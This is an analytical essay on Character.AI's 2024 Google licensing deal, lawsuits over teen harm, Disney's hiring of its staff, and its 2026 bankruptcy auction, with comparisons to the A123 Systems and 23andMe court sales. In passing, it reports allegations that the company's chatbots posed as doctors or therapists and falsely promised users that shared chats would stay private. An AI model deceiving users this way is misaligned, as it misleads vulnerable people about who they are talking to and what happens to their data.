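Reports of the price differ. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024), a digest from the week of the deal, gives a licence fee of $2 billion, meant to help buy out early investors. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes a $2.7 billion deal that included the licence and the founders' return. The larger figure came out some weeks after the deal and probably covers everything Google paid. OODA Loop also reports that the two companies had considered an outright acquisition but concluded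 that regulators were unlikely to allow it.

On either figure, the investors made a good return on a company valued at $1 billion a year earlier, and nobody involved needed anything from a government. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes Shazeer as a majority shareholder, so the researcher Google most wanted could probably also decide whether the company took the deal.

The remaining company kept the app, website, brand and users, and its employees became its owners. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* describes the company a year later, with about 70 staff and a new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, formerly of Meta. It had stopped developing its own models and relied on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others. Revenue was running at about $30 million a year, mostly from $9.99 monthly subscriptions. The company was looking for a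 buyer, or for a few hundred million dollars from new investors at a valuation of over $1 billion.

Once Character.AI stopped training its own models, limits on training would have had little effect, and anyone could already download the weights of the models it had switched to. A government could still ask for changes to the product, such as age checks, filters and warnings. Anyone concerned about what the original team might build next would have had to raise it with Google.

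### The lawsuits

In October 2024, two months after the Google deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming an attachment to one of Character.AI's chatbots. Families in several other states also sued over suicides and psychological harm.

The families sued Google because, according to their lawyers, the founders had developed the underlying technology while they still worked there, as Nolan explains. A federal judge in Florida found the case against Google strong enough to continue, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026). The surviving claims included that Google had supplied a component of the product and that it had knowingly assisted Character.AI. The judge was deciding only whether the claims were plausible, not whether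 they were true.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several of the suits. They didn't disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The settlements may not have been final when Character.AI went bankrupt, since CNA described the company's agreements with five families as preliminary in October. If Character.AI still owed the families money, they would have had to join its other creditors, while Google could easily pay its own share.

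The settlement shows that a licence-and-hire deal doesn't protect the larger company from being sued, but it is weak evidence that the larger company inherits the smaller one's liabilities. The families' case against Google depended heavily on what Google had done before the deal. A buyer with no earlier connection to the product would be much harder to hold liable. Because the parties settled, no court decided how far Google's responsibility went.

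Kentucky sued Character.AI, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google, on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. Kentucky argues that the founders are personally responsible because they designed the product, wrote much of its code and directed the company. It also alleges that they knew the dangers from their time on LaMDA, which Google had held back over unresolved safety concerns. As evidence of their attitude, it quotes Shazeer telling an interviewer in 2023 that they wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

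Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. The surrender of profits may matter most against the founders, who received a large part of their money from the Google deal. But Kentucky would have to connect that money to the alleged misconduct, and Google was presumably paying mainly for the founders' skills and technology.

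Other authorities were also pursuing the company. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that Pennsylvania sued over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors, and that Texas investigated what its attorney general called misleading claims about mental health. According to iXBT, 46 states and territories took part in a joint investigation. The federal government and authorities in the UK, Italy, Russia and Australia had also opened inquiries.

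### Disney takes most of the rest

In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Disney was worried about money and about lasting damage to its brand. Its letter cited research in which chatbots on the platform engaged in sexual exploitation. Character.AI removed the characters. A year later, Disney made Anand its first chief technology officer and hired most of his staff.

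Reports of the hiring give different figures, but most are consistent. Disney agreed to offer jobs to at least 60 people, according to Mathur's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. It hired 66 of the 86 employees, including Anand, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish account based on Reuters. Their combined pay is about $60 million a year, or roughly $900,000 each, and the $180 million in Realtid appears to be the same commitment over three years. Laughing Place's *After Hiring its CEO, Disney is Spending $60 million on Character.ai Employees* adds a $30 million pool for those who stay, though it's unclear whether the three-year total includes this. The pay figures became public about a week after the bankruptcy filing of 12 October, when most of the staff had already moved.

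The perpetual, non-exclusive licence has a headline price of $20 million. iXBT says it covers much of the company's code, tools and infrastructure, including its systems for moderating chats and estimating users' ages. It excludes the website and user data. Disney had already paid $5.5 million and would pay another $12.5 million if it won the auction, for a total of $18 million. The other $2 million may depend on later events, since Legal Reader gives the price as "up to" $20 million.

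Because the licence is non-exclusive, Character.AI kept the safety tools and could pass them on to whoever bought the platform. However, most of the people who knew how to maintain and improve them now worked for Disney. Disney agreed to lend some of these staff back for a limited period so that Character.AI could operate safely during the sale (PYMNTS, *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal*, 2026).

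### Why Disney wanted a bankruptcy

Mathur reports that court filings show Disney required the technology deal to go through bankruptcy, citing Character.AI's shrinking cash and growing legal and regulatory risks. Neither company has publicly confirmed this condition, iXBT notes, and the evidence for it is what Character.AI's lawyers wrote in the filings.

A buyer has a clear legal reason to impose such a requirement. In the United States, a company that buys another's assets doesn't normally take on its liabilities, but courts may make an exception if the deal was a merger in practice, or if the buyer is really the old company under a new name. A plaintiff could have argued that one of these exceptions applied to Disney, which had taken the chief executive, more than three-quarters of the staff and a permanent right to the technology. The argument would have been difficult, because the exceptions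 usually require the old owners to hold a stake in the new business, and Disney was paying cash. But a company as rich as Disney would still attract such claims, and a bankruptcy court can largely remove the risk in advance.

The draft order that iXBT describes would leave the liabilities and lawsuits with Character.AI and state that the deal is not a merger. That statement concerns who is responsible for the old company's debts. It wouldn't prevent a competition authority from treating the deal as a merger under its own law, as the British and German authorities did with Microsoft and Inflection.

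Disney and the departing employees had also negotiated releases from legal claims. Realtid reports that the judge let the sale process go ahead in November without approving these releases, which could be considered separately. The company's statement on the auction, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), lists "certain Company claims" among Disney's purchases. If these include claims against Disney or its new employees, buying them would have much the same effect as a release, because Disney wouldn't sue itself. But the company can sell only its own claims, not those of the families or the states. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling on the drug maker Purdue Pharma, a bankruptcy plan generally can't cancel claims against third parties without the claimants' consent.

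### Whom a state could still reach

A bankruptcy filing would stop most lawsuits against the company, but not those that governments bring to enforce consumer protection and public safety laws. Kentucky could therefore continue its case and win an injunction or penalties, though it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

The states wouldn't have much to collect. The winning bidder for the app and business offered $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Together with Disney's licence, that would raise about $45 million if the judge approved both sales. Even the low end of the company's estimated liabilities, $50 million, exceeded that, and the company was still losing money and paying for a bankruptcy. The states would also be competing with other creditors, including any families who hadn't been paid.

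The company also could not easily change its product. It had about 20 employees left and depended on Disney's temporary help. If a state had demanded a better age check, Character.AI would have had trouble building it, because the engineers best able to do so worked for Disney, and Disney had agreed only to help keep the platform running and support the sale. Character.AI could still switch features off, which takes less work, but removing popular features would have made the platform harder to sell.

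The founders are probably better able to pay, but they can't change Character.AI. They left in August 2024, so it would be difficult to hold them responsible for later design decisions. Kentucky also has to persuade its courts that the founders' role in a product used in the state gives those courts jurisdiction over two Californians.

Google can pay almost any judgment, and the families have shown that a claim against it can survive an early challenge. But Kentucky's account would be an awkward basis for suing Google, because in it Google's executives held LaMDA back because of the risks, and the founders left to release something similar. A state suing Google would have to emphasise what Google did later, including any help it gave Character.AI.

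Disney is the hardest of the four to hold liable for past harm, because it had no part in designing the chatbots and had complained about them. States can regulate whatever it builds with the technology, but that gives them no obvious claim to compensation for harm done before Disney became involved.

There may be another way to recover some of the Google money. Bankruptcy law allows recovery of payments a company made for too little in return, if it was insolvent at the time or the payments left it with too little capital. Character.AI filed about 26 months after the Google deal, which is outside the usual federal limit of two years but within the four years that state laws often allow. But the claim would normally belong to the bankrupt company, which would have to show that the deal left it short of capital in 2024. That would be hard because it stayed in business for two more years and,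 as Kentucky itself notes, announced that the deal brought it expanded funding.

### How lawsuits can encourage this kind of deal

Suppose a start-up's team and technology are worth 100 to a larger company, and the start-up faces lawsuits expected to cost 60. The larger company would pay at most 40 for the whole start-up, but up to 100 for the team and a licence to the technology if the start-up remained liable for the lawsuits. If the expected cost of the lawsuits rises to 90, the most it would pay for the whole start-up falls to 10, while the team and licence are still worth 100 to it.

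Something like this seems to have happened to Character.AI. It had looked for a buyer or investor without success, and according to the court documents that iXBT describes, the lawsuits and regulatory risk put people off. Disney then got most of what it wanted without taking on those risks. So enforcement by the states and families may have helped rule out an ordinary acquisition, in which a wealthy new owner would have been responsible for the old claims and for fixing the product.

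The team's share of the value also bypasses the company. Disney's pay commitment over three years is nine times the licence fee, and creditors have no claim on it. Most of it is pay for future work rather than money taken from the creditors. But some of it may reflect what Disney saved by not buying the company, which the employees could bargain for because they were free to refuse the move.

Disney's defenders could say that there was little left to save. Character.AI's lawyer told the court that employees had "lost faith in the company's trajectory", CNA reports. Without Disney, the same engineers might have left for several employers, none of which would have lent them back. The platform might then have closed suddenly, with nobody to look after its users or their data. This argument is reasonable for September 2026 but less so for 2024, when Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had all shown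 interest in the company, according to Mint.

The states and families had more influence while Character.AI still expected to have a future. In October 2025, amid a growing number of lawsuits and a federal inquiry, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. Kentucky argues that children could get round the ban by entering a false birth date, but the ban was still a costly concession for a company that depended on subscriptions and advertising. The company had recently been trying to raise money at a valuation of more than $1 billion, so it had good reason to look safe to investors. The Los Angeles Times reports that the lawsuits also prompted California to pass new rules for chatbots. Rules like these apply to whoever operates the product, even if the original company doesn't survive.

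By October 2026 the company was already negotiating with the states, hoping to use the bankruptcy to settle all the claims against it together. But a settlement is worth less to a company that is selling everything it has than to one that hopes to keep growing, so the states could expect smaller concessions from it.

The lawsuits against Google and the founders may still have affected the second deal. Google needed no court's permission in 2024, and the public learned of the arrangement when it was announced. Disney could see what had happened to Google afterwards, and it insisted on a bankruptcy, which gave the states a court in which to object and a timetable for doing so. They could object only to the licence, because the hiring needed no court approval. In November the state attorneys general asked the judge to halt the sale to Disney, arguing that Disney had locked down the deal before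 the bankruptcy began, according to *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale* (Archer, 2026). By then the staff had been at Disney for weeks, and the judge could refuse the licence but could not send them back.

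## Character.AI's bankruptcy auction, 2026: what the states asked for and got

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (case 26-11603, Judge Brendan Shannon). By then most of its staff worked for Disney, but the company still owned its platform, its models and its users' chats, and it needed the judge's permission to sell them. State attorneys general tried to use that requirement to bind the next owner. The company announced its winning bidders on 2 December. As of 4 December the judge had not ruled on the sales and was due to hear them on 7 and 8 December, so the terms could still change.

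### How the auction worked

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its main assets with a judge's approval, without first agreeing a full reorganisation plan with its creditors. The company usually finds a stalking horse, a first bidder whose offer sets the minimum price. It then asks the judge to approve the bidding rules, holds an auction, and asks the judge to approve the sale.

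Character.AI offered its assets in two lots, each with its own opening bidder, or stalking horse. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the bidding order of 4 November approved Disney as the stalking horse for the technology licence and let the company name another for everything else. On 14 November it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered $10 million in cash for the platform and agreed to take on some liabilities. Bids were due at noon on 24 November, and the auction took place on 1 December, seven weeks after the bankruptcy filing.

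A stalking horse pays lawyers and analysts to examine a business it may not get, so it normally asks to be compensated if someone outbids it. Smirks and Pangs wanted a break-up fee of $350,000, or 3.5% of its cash offer.

Before the bankruptcy, the company's banker approached 28 potential buyers and got one offer, which was unusable (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). In bankruptcy, at least two companies wanted the platform, and the winning cash bid was almost two and a half times the opening one. This is probably partly because a court can transfer a business without the old lawsuits that had put buyers off. If so, the option of a court sale improved the company's alternatives to public rescue and reduced a government's leverage. The two attempts to sell aren't fully comparable, because the company's price expectations had presumably fallen by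 the second, and bidders knew that the platform would close if nobody bought it.

### What the law gives the buyer

The directors of a company in Chapter 11 have a duty to get as much value from its assets as they can for its creditors. Judges generally accept the directors' choice of bidder if the directors had sound business reasons and ran a fair process. This makes it hard to favour a bidder for its safety promises. If one bidder offers $25 million and another offers $24 million with strong age checks, the creditors are better off with the $25 million.

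The bidding rules provide one way round this. They let the company choose a "higher or otherwise better" offer, and an offer that the states have agreed not to fight is more likely to close. A bidder could therefore accept some safety conditions instead of raising its price. How much that is worth depends on how likely the states are to block or delay the sale.

Section 363(f) allows a sale free of others' interests in the property if the case meets one of five conditions, such as the holder's consent or a genuine dispute about the claim. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware has read "interests" broadly. In 2003 it let American Airlines take the assets of the bankrupt airline TWA free of discrimination claims by TWA employees. Claims over Character.AI's past conduct would probably likewise stay with the old company, and the claimants would seek payment from the sale proceeds. But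 the buyer would still have to obey the law when running the platform.

Under section 363(m), a buyer who acted in good faith would keep what it had bought even if the states won an appeal against the sale, unless a court had suspended the sale in the meantime. The company expects to close both sales around 31 December, so the states have to win at the hearing or get a suspension within about three weeks after it. Sale orders normally take effect only after 14 days, which gives opponents some time, but judges often waive the delay.

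### What the law leaves to the states

Section 362(b)(4) allows regulatory cases such as Kentucky's to continue during a bankruptcy, but it does not give the states a veto over a sale.

The states also relied on section 959(b) of title 28 of the US Code, which requires a bankrupt company to manage and operate its property under state law. They argued that this prevented Character.AI from using bankruptcy to get around state privacy laws, as Athrappully reported in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (2026). The company could reply that selling property is different from managing or operating it, and courts have disagreed about how far the duty applies to a liquidating company.

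If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information to outsiders, it must either sell the information in a way that fits the policy or get the judge's approval after a privacy ombudsman is appointed. The judge can't approve the sale if someone has shown that it would break other laws. Under section 332, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appoints the ombudsman. The ombudsman advises the judge on what consumers would lose or gain in privacy and on less harmful alternatives, but can't stop a sale.

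It was unclear whether this rule applied to Character.AI. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) sets out the contradictory statements. The policy allowed the company to disclose information in connection with a sale of its assets. A separate notice told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The chatbots had also made promises, including that anything a user shared "stays just between you and me". The company argued that its policy permitted the transfer.

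### The conditions the states wanted

On 14 October, two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice of interest. It warned potential buyers of the regulatory problems they would have to deal with, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*, and reserved the states' right to object later. At a hearing the same day, the states' lawyer, Abigail Ryan, said they were willing to work with buyers but did not want past harms to "start over with a new purchaser", CNA reported.

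Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, counts nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Published accounts of the states' demands describe six distinct ones, which may not match the nine items one for one:

- an effective system for checking users' ages;
- limits on minors' interactions with the chatbots;
- safety mechanisms for users in crisis;
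- a chance for users to see and delete their data before any sale;
- limits on how a buyer could use private conversations;
- a bar on weakening the existing safety measures.

UA.News' *40 US state attorneys general demand data protections from Character.AI* lists age checks, limits for minors, crisis mechanisms and data deletion among the states' demands. WFAE's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson raises concerns about user data* (2026) specifies that users should be able to delete their data before a sale and that a buyer's use of chats should be limited. CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case* reports the demand for a bar on weaker safety measures.

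The states had reason to ask for that bar because Character.AI's 2025 ban on open-ended chats for under-18s was voluntary. Alaska's acting attorney general warned that a future buyer could reverse the restrictions, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*. A buyer that had just paid for the platform might well want to win back its lost teenage users.

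### The dispute over the bidding rules

The states objected to the company's proposed bidding rules on 23 October. According to Realtid, they argued that the process favoured Disney and that Disney had made the company less attractive to other bidders by hiring its staff. The US Trustee also objected. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge indicated that he would overrule the objections. The court entered the bidding order on 4 November but did not approve the legal releases that Disney wanted.

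The next day, the company filed a 48-page standard contract for platform bidders, with the price and the list of assets left blank. Rijo found that it contained none of the states' nine conditions. The contract used "material adverse effects" to measure problems on the company's side, and it excluded objections and investigations by attorneys general from them. A buyer who signed it would therefore have struggled to withdraw over the states' objections or a new inquiry. This weakened one of the states' few threats, which they might otherwise have used to frighten a bidder into negotiating with them.

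The states had more success in getting an ombudsman, although they weren't the only ones who asked. On 27 October the US Trustee told the court it needed one to advise on which data the company could sell and on what terms, as Smalley reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). Three days later the judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). He approved an appointment on 17 November, and the US Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson the next day.

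*Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the judge used the company's draft of the order, which gave the ombudsman a narrower role than the states had proposed. It isn't clear what the narrower role leaves out. In North Carolina's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the review covers user accounts, chats, sensitive information and "AI-related assets and platform operations". Although that sounds broad, the ombudsman's task is still to advise on consumer privacy, so she would have little reason to examine what the models can do unless it affected users' information.

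### The objection in November

The states had difficulty assessing one bidder, Smirks and Pangs. Character.AI named it on a Saturday, with objections due the following Wednesday, and initially kept the bidder's backer secret. The contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. The only employee it required the buyer to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company told the court that it had no connection with the bidder. The judge has to consider such details because a buyer that colluded with the seller is not a good-faith purchaser.

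The states filed their objection on 20 November. By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). More than 2.1 million of the 21 million US accounts were registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The company's data linked each chat to a user's profile and included risk scores for users it had flagged.

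The states' main complaint was that the contract put no duties on the buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) explains that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could pass the data to a related company without telling anyone. The states also objected that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that neither the court nor the states had seen. Finally, they argued that selling some of the data might break federal law, which generally forbids companies to disclose information about children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.

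The contract did contain some terms about data. Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) describes a clause excluding anything the company was legally required to delete before closing because of a valid request. In another clause, the company stated that it had the necessary consents and that the buyer could continue processing the data for the same purposes. But the seller gave this assurance to the buyer, so if it proved false, the buyer might have a claim against a bankrupt company, while users would gain nothing.

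The states asked the judge to reject the sale terms, the bidder and its break-up fee. If he refused, they wanted the sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive conversations, such as those about self-harm or medical problems, and to include conditions protecting users. They also asked him to exclude the models the company had trained on the sensitive data, as Jones reported in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026).

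### Could the judge have held back the models?

The request about the models was probably the states' most demanding. A model can retain personal information from its training data, and people can sometimes extract it, so deleting a child's chats may not remove them from the product. The states pointed to FTC orders. One from 2022 required WW International, the owner of Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with data they had collected from children under 13. An earlier order against the photo app Everalbum covered models built with users' biometric data.

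Jones argues that the judge should pause the sale until he knows how Character.AI built its models. That might be practical, because the states' filings indicate that the company told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Someone could check those records and perhaps separate the affected models from the others.

But the FTC orders followed cases about those companies' use of data, whereas this judge was reviewing only a proposed sale, with no finding that Character.AI had trained its models illegally. Leaving a model out of the sale also wouldn't have destroyed it, because the bankrupt company would have kept it. At the company's rate of loss before the filing, a month's pause would have used up about a third of the eventual cash price, although its costs must have fallen after most of the staff left.

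On 24 November the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, on condition that Character.AI name the people behind it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and Exame names the fund as Octave Fund I LLC. The US Trustee and the ombudsman, who had both objected to the secrecy, dropped their objections to the choice of bidder but could still contest other parts of the sale. Rival bids were due the same day, so the disclosure probably came too late to influence them. The states did learn who the buyer was two weeks before the sale hearing.

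### What the company sold

Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The rest may be mostly liabilities that the buyer would take on, since its opening offer also included some. Immersive Holdings became the backup bidder and can buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs fails to close.

The sale covers the website, apps and brand, as well as 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It also includes the AI models, which the November contract listed with their parameters (the weights), along with training datasets and records of users' consent. The buyer would therefore get what it needed to run the models and much of what it needed to train them further.

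The company did not name the models in its announcement. Because it had switched to open models by 2025, the package may contain both older in-house models and modified versions of open ones. Training on Character.AI's conversations is probably what distinguishes the modified versions. This training gives them their commercial value and is also why the states objected.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs.

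### How the result compares with the demands

The table shows where the six published demands from October, and four from November, stood on 4 December. A "pledge" is a public statement that is not known to be a term of the sale.

| What the states wanted | Position on 4 December 2026 | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Effective age checks | No published duty on the buyer | Nobody |
| Limits on minors' chats | The 2025 ban remains, but no published term requires the buyer to keep it | The company, before the bankruptcy |
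| Crisis safeguards | Existing measures, plus a general pledge on safety | The company and the bidder |
| Access and deletion before a sale | The contract leaves out data the company already had to delete; no wider right announced | Existing law and the contract |
| Limits on a buyer's use of chats | The seller's assurance about continued use, but no published restriction for users' benefit | The contract |
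| No weakening of safety measures | A general pledge to maintain high standards | The bidder |
| No transfer of minors' chats | The company has said it will exclude under-18 accounts and their data | The company and the bidder, after the states objected |
| No transfer of other sensitive chats | No exclusion announced | Nobody |
| No transfer of models trained on them | The sale includes the AI models | Nobody |
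| Rejection of Smirks and Pangs | The judge accepted it once the company agreed to name its backer | The judge required the disclosure |

The exclusion of minors' data is the most important concession. The contract filed on 16 November included account data and chats, the states objected to the inclusion of minors on 20 November, and the company announced the exclusion on 2 December. Engadget thought the exclusion appeared to address the states' concerns, and the timing makes that likely. But the buyer also had its own reasons to agree. Minors could no longer have open-ended chats on the platform, so their accounts were probably worth little to the buyer, and taking their data might have broken federal law. The cash bid rose by $14.7 million over the opening offer even though the buyer gave up these accounts.

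The exclusion also has gaps. Children who gave a false age may be among the adult accounts, unless the company uses its own age estimates as well as the registered ages. About 19 million other US accounts would still transfer, including those of adults who discussed suicide or illness with a chatbot that claimed to be a therapist. The announcement also didn't explain what would happen to the minors' data, which the bankrupt company still has and will have to delete or otherwise dispose of when it closes.

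The states got the ombudsman and the name of the backer from the court itself. Both gave the judge and the states more information, but neither put any duty on the buyer. The states can claim only part of the credit, because the US Trustee had asked for the ombudsman and objected to the secrecy. The ombudsman might still persuade the judge to add protections to the sale order.

The states would benefit if the judge put the exclusion of minors' data and the safety pledge into that order, because breaching either would then violate a court order. At present they would have to rely on consumer protection law, for example by arguing that breaking a public promise is a deceptive practice. A settlement is also possible. Many of the states that objected to the sale of 23andMe resolved their objections before or during the hearing, according to the opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern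 District of Missouri.

Some of what the states wanted may come from legislation instead. They pointed out that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027, a day after the expected closing. The new owner would have to follow those laws whatever it had promised in the auction. But most of the 41 states in the coalition aren't among those four, which may be why they sought similar protections through the sale.

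### Why the states had so little leverage

The states could tolerate a failed sale better than most governments could tolerate the collapse of a large AI lab. If the platform closed, users would lose a companion they might be attached to, but the chatbots the states considered dangerous would also stop running. The states could therefore credibly threaten to oppose the sale. But the company needed nothing from them that they could refuse to provide. It needed the judge's approval, and his main concern was what the creditors would receive.

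The states could make the sale slower and less certain, which gave the company and the bidder a reason to accept inexpensive conditions, such as leaving out minors' accounts, but not conditions that would remove much of the platform's value. Excluding the models or all sensitive chats would probably have cost a bidder far more than a few weeks of delay. The outcome fits the bargaining model fairly well, though it is only one case and the judge could still impose more conditions.

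### Users and data, not dangerous capabilities

The states' published demands did not address the risks people usually associate with the most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The states did not ask for outside tests of such capabilities, protection of the weights against theft, or limits on training. These omissions were reasonable because Character.AI ran an entertainment product largely on other developers' models. Families and states alleged harm from conversations with children, and causing that harm did not require a more capable model.

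A similar sale by a frontier lab would be more worrying. In this case, a company formed the day before it was selected became the leading candidate to receive the weights, and the judge ordered the disclosure of its backer only a week before the auction. The officials who pressed for that disclosure were responsible for overseeing the bankruptcy process and protecting consumers' privacy. A lab that sold only to businesses might have no privacy ombudsman, because it might hold little personal information about consumers. CFIUS could examine the sale only if the buyer had foreign investors.

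The states' arguments could still be useful in such a case. If a state had a law on securing weights or reporting incidents, it could cite section 959(b) to insist that the bankrupt lab keep complying while the lab looked for a buyer. The state could also demand that the buyer comply after the sale. But the law would have to exist already and apply to both companies, because a bankruptcy judge has no general power to write safety rules for AI models.

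## A123 Systems and 23andMe: earlier court sales with conditions attached

In two earlier bankruptcies, governments got firmer terms from a court sale than the states had got from Character.AI's by 4 December 2026. Federal officials could block the 2013 sale of the battery maker A123 Systems to a Chinese buyer on security grounds. When 23andMe sold its customers' genetic data in 2025, several states had laws that arguably required each customer's consent.

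### A123's sale to Wanxiang

A123, based in Massachusetts, made lithium-ion batteries for electric cars, power grids and the armed forces. The US Department of Energy had awarded it a $249.1 million grant and paid out $132 million of it, according to Skadden (2013), the law firm that represented A123 in its security review. A123 filed for Chapter 11 in October 2012. Johnson Controls, an American car-parts maker, offered $125 million for the automotive business. In December, Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts maker, won most of the company with a bid of $256.6 million, beating a joint bid from Johnson Controls and Japan's NEC.

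A bankruptcy judge approved the sale within days, but Wanxiang still needed clearance from CFIUS. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the committee used its initial 30 days and planned to continue into a 45-day extension. Wanxiang announced on 29 January 2013 that CFIUS had cleared the sale.

By then the parties had removed the most sensitive part of the business from the deal. Navitas Systems, an Illinois company, bought A123's government unit for $2.25 million. According to National Law Review's *Chinese Auto Parts Maker Buys A123 Systems*, the purchase included a Michigan site and its employees, another 11 engineers from the automotive side, and the unit's patents and government contracts. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Clearance of Controversial Transaction Demonstrates Focus on National Security, Not Politics* says the separation was most likely meant to help with CFIUS clearance,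 but it's unclear whether officials had asked for it or the parties had acted first. Either way, the government's power to block the sale probably led to the condition. The condition also cost little, since the government unit sold for less than 1% of what the two buyers paid in total.

The separation was incomplete because Navitas also acquired a right to buy cells and components from A123, which meant a supplier to the US military could end up depending on a Chinese-owned company. Representative Marsha Blackburn questioned whether Navitas could make military-grade batteries without Wanxiang's help, and asked whether the deal barred Wanxiang from receiving technical data about A123's military products (Chase, 2013, *Wanxiang says panel approves A123 sale*). The public can't tell whether CFIUS dealt with these concerns, because the law forbids the committee to disclose what companies file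 with it.

CFIUS could credibly have refused to approve Wanxiang's purchase of A123 because there was another serious bidder. Blocking the sale would probably have cost the creditors money without closing the factories. Johnson Controls, which stood to gain from a refusal, lobbied for one, as did some members of Congress.

### What the grant gave the government

The public money paid to A123 came to about half of Wanxiang's purchase price, but it gave the government limited control over the sale. The Department of Energy said it had liens on A123's property and equipment, according to S&P Global. The Justice Department also claimed a right to veto the sale, according to Gardner Business Media's *A123 Sale Wins Court Approval*, but it isn't known to have used that right.

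The grant's only published condition concerned the factories. Chase quotes a Department of Energy spokesman as saying that the plants and equipment the grant had partly paid for must stay in Michigan and keep operating. The spokesman also said that the money had gone on building factories at two sites, not on technology or research, though critics in Congress thought taxpayers had paid for technology that was now going to a foreign company.

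The government could also no longer pressure Wanxiang by withholding the unpaid half of the grant, because an official had already said that A123 wouldn't receive it. In the bargaining model, money already spent gives a government no leverage unless the original agreement reserved some rights.

A government that subsidises an AI lab's data centre could end up in the same position. It might be able to keep the building running while the weights went to someone else. To influence where the weights go, it would need a right to approve their transfer, written into the grant or loan while the lab still wanted the money. A lien on the weights would be less useful, because it mainly secures repayment.

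### 23andMe's two bidders

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, under pressure from legal claims over a 2023 data breach that had affected about 7 million customers. It still had about 13 million customers. Judge Brian Walsh's opinion for the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri describes a May auction with seven bidders and an opening bid of $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to buy the business, was the backup bidder at $146 million.

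After the auction closed, TTAM offered $305 million. 23andMe got the judge's permission to hold a final round of bidding on 13 June, and Regeneron didn't bid again. According to the opinion, the extra round was held because of TTAM's higher offer, so the states probably didn't cause the change of buyer.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mostly over privacy. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Objection to Sale* (2025) reproduces the joint objection they filed on 9 June. They also sued separately to ensure that consumers had full control over their genetic information, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025).

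The strongest objections relied on genetic privacy laws in California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah. These laws generally require a genetic-testing company to get a customer's separate, express consent before transferring or disclosing their data to a third party. Consent given at sign-up doesn't count, nor does failing to reply to an email. If the laws applied, TTAM would lose every customer in those states who didn't reply. Wojcicki testified that the customers in California and Texas alone were equivalent to about three years of growth.

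The privacy ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, reported on 11 June that he couldn't conclude with certainty that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policies, or rule out that it would break the state laws. He wanted separate consent from every customer, even if the law didn't require it. Failing that, he proposed letting TTAM hold the data but not use any customer's information until that customer agreed. His weakest option was to notify customers of the sale and tell them they could delete their data.

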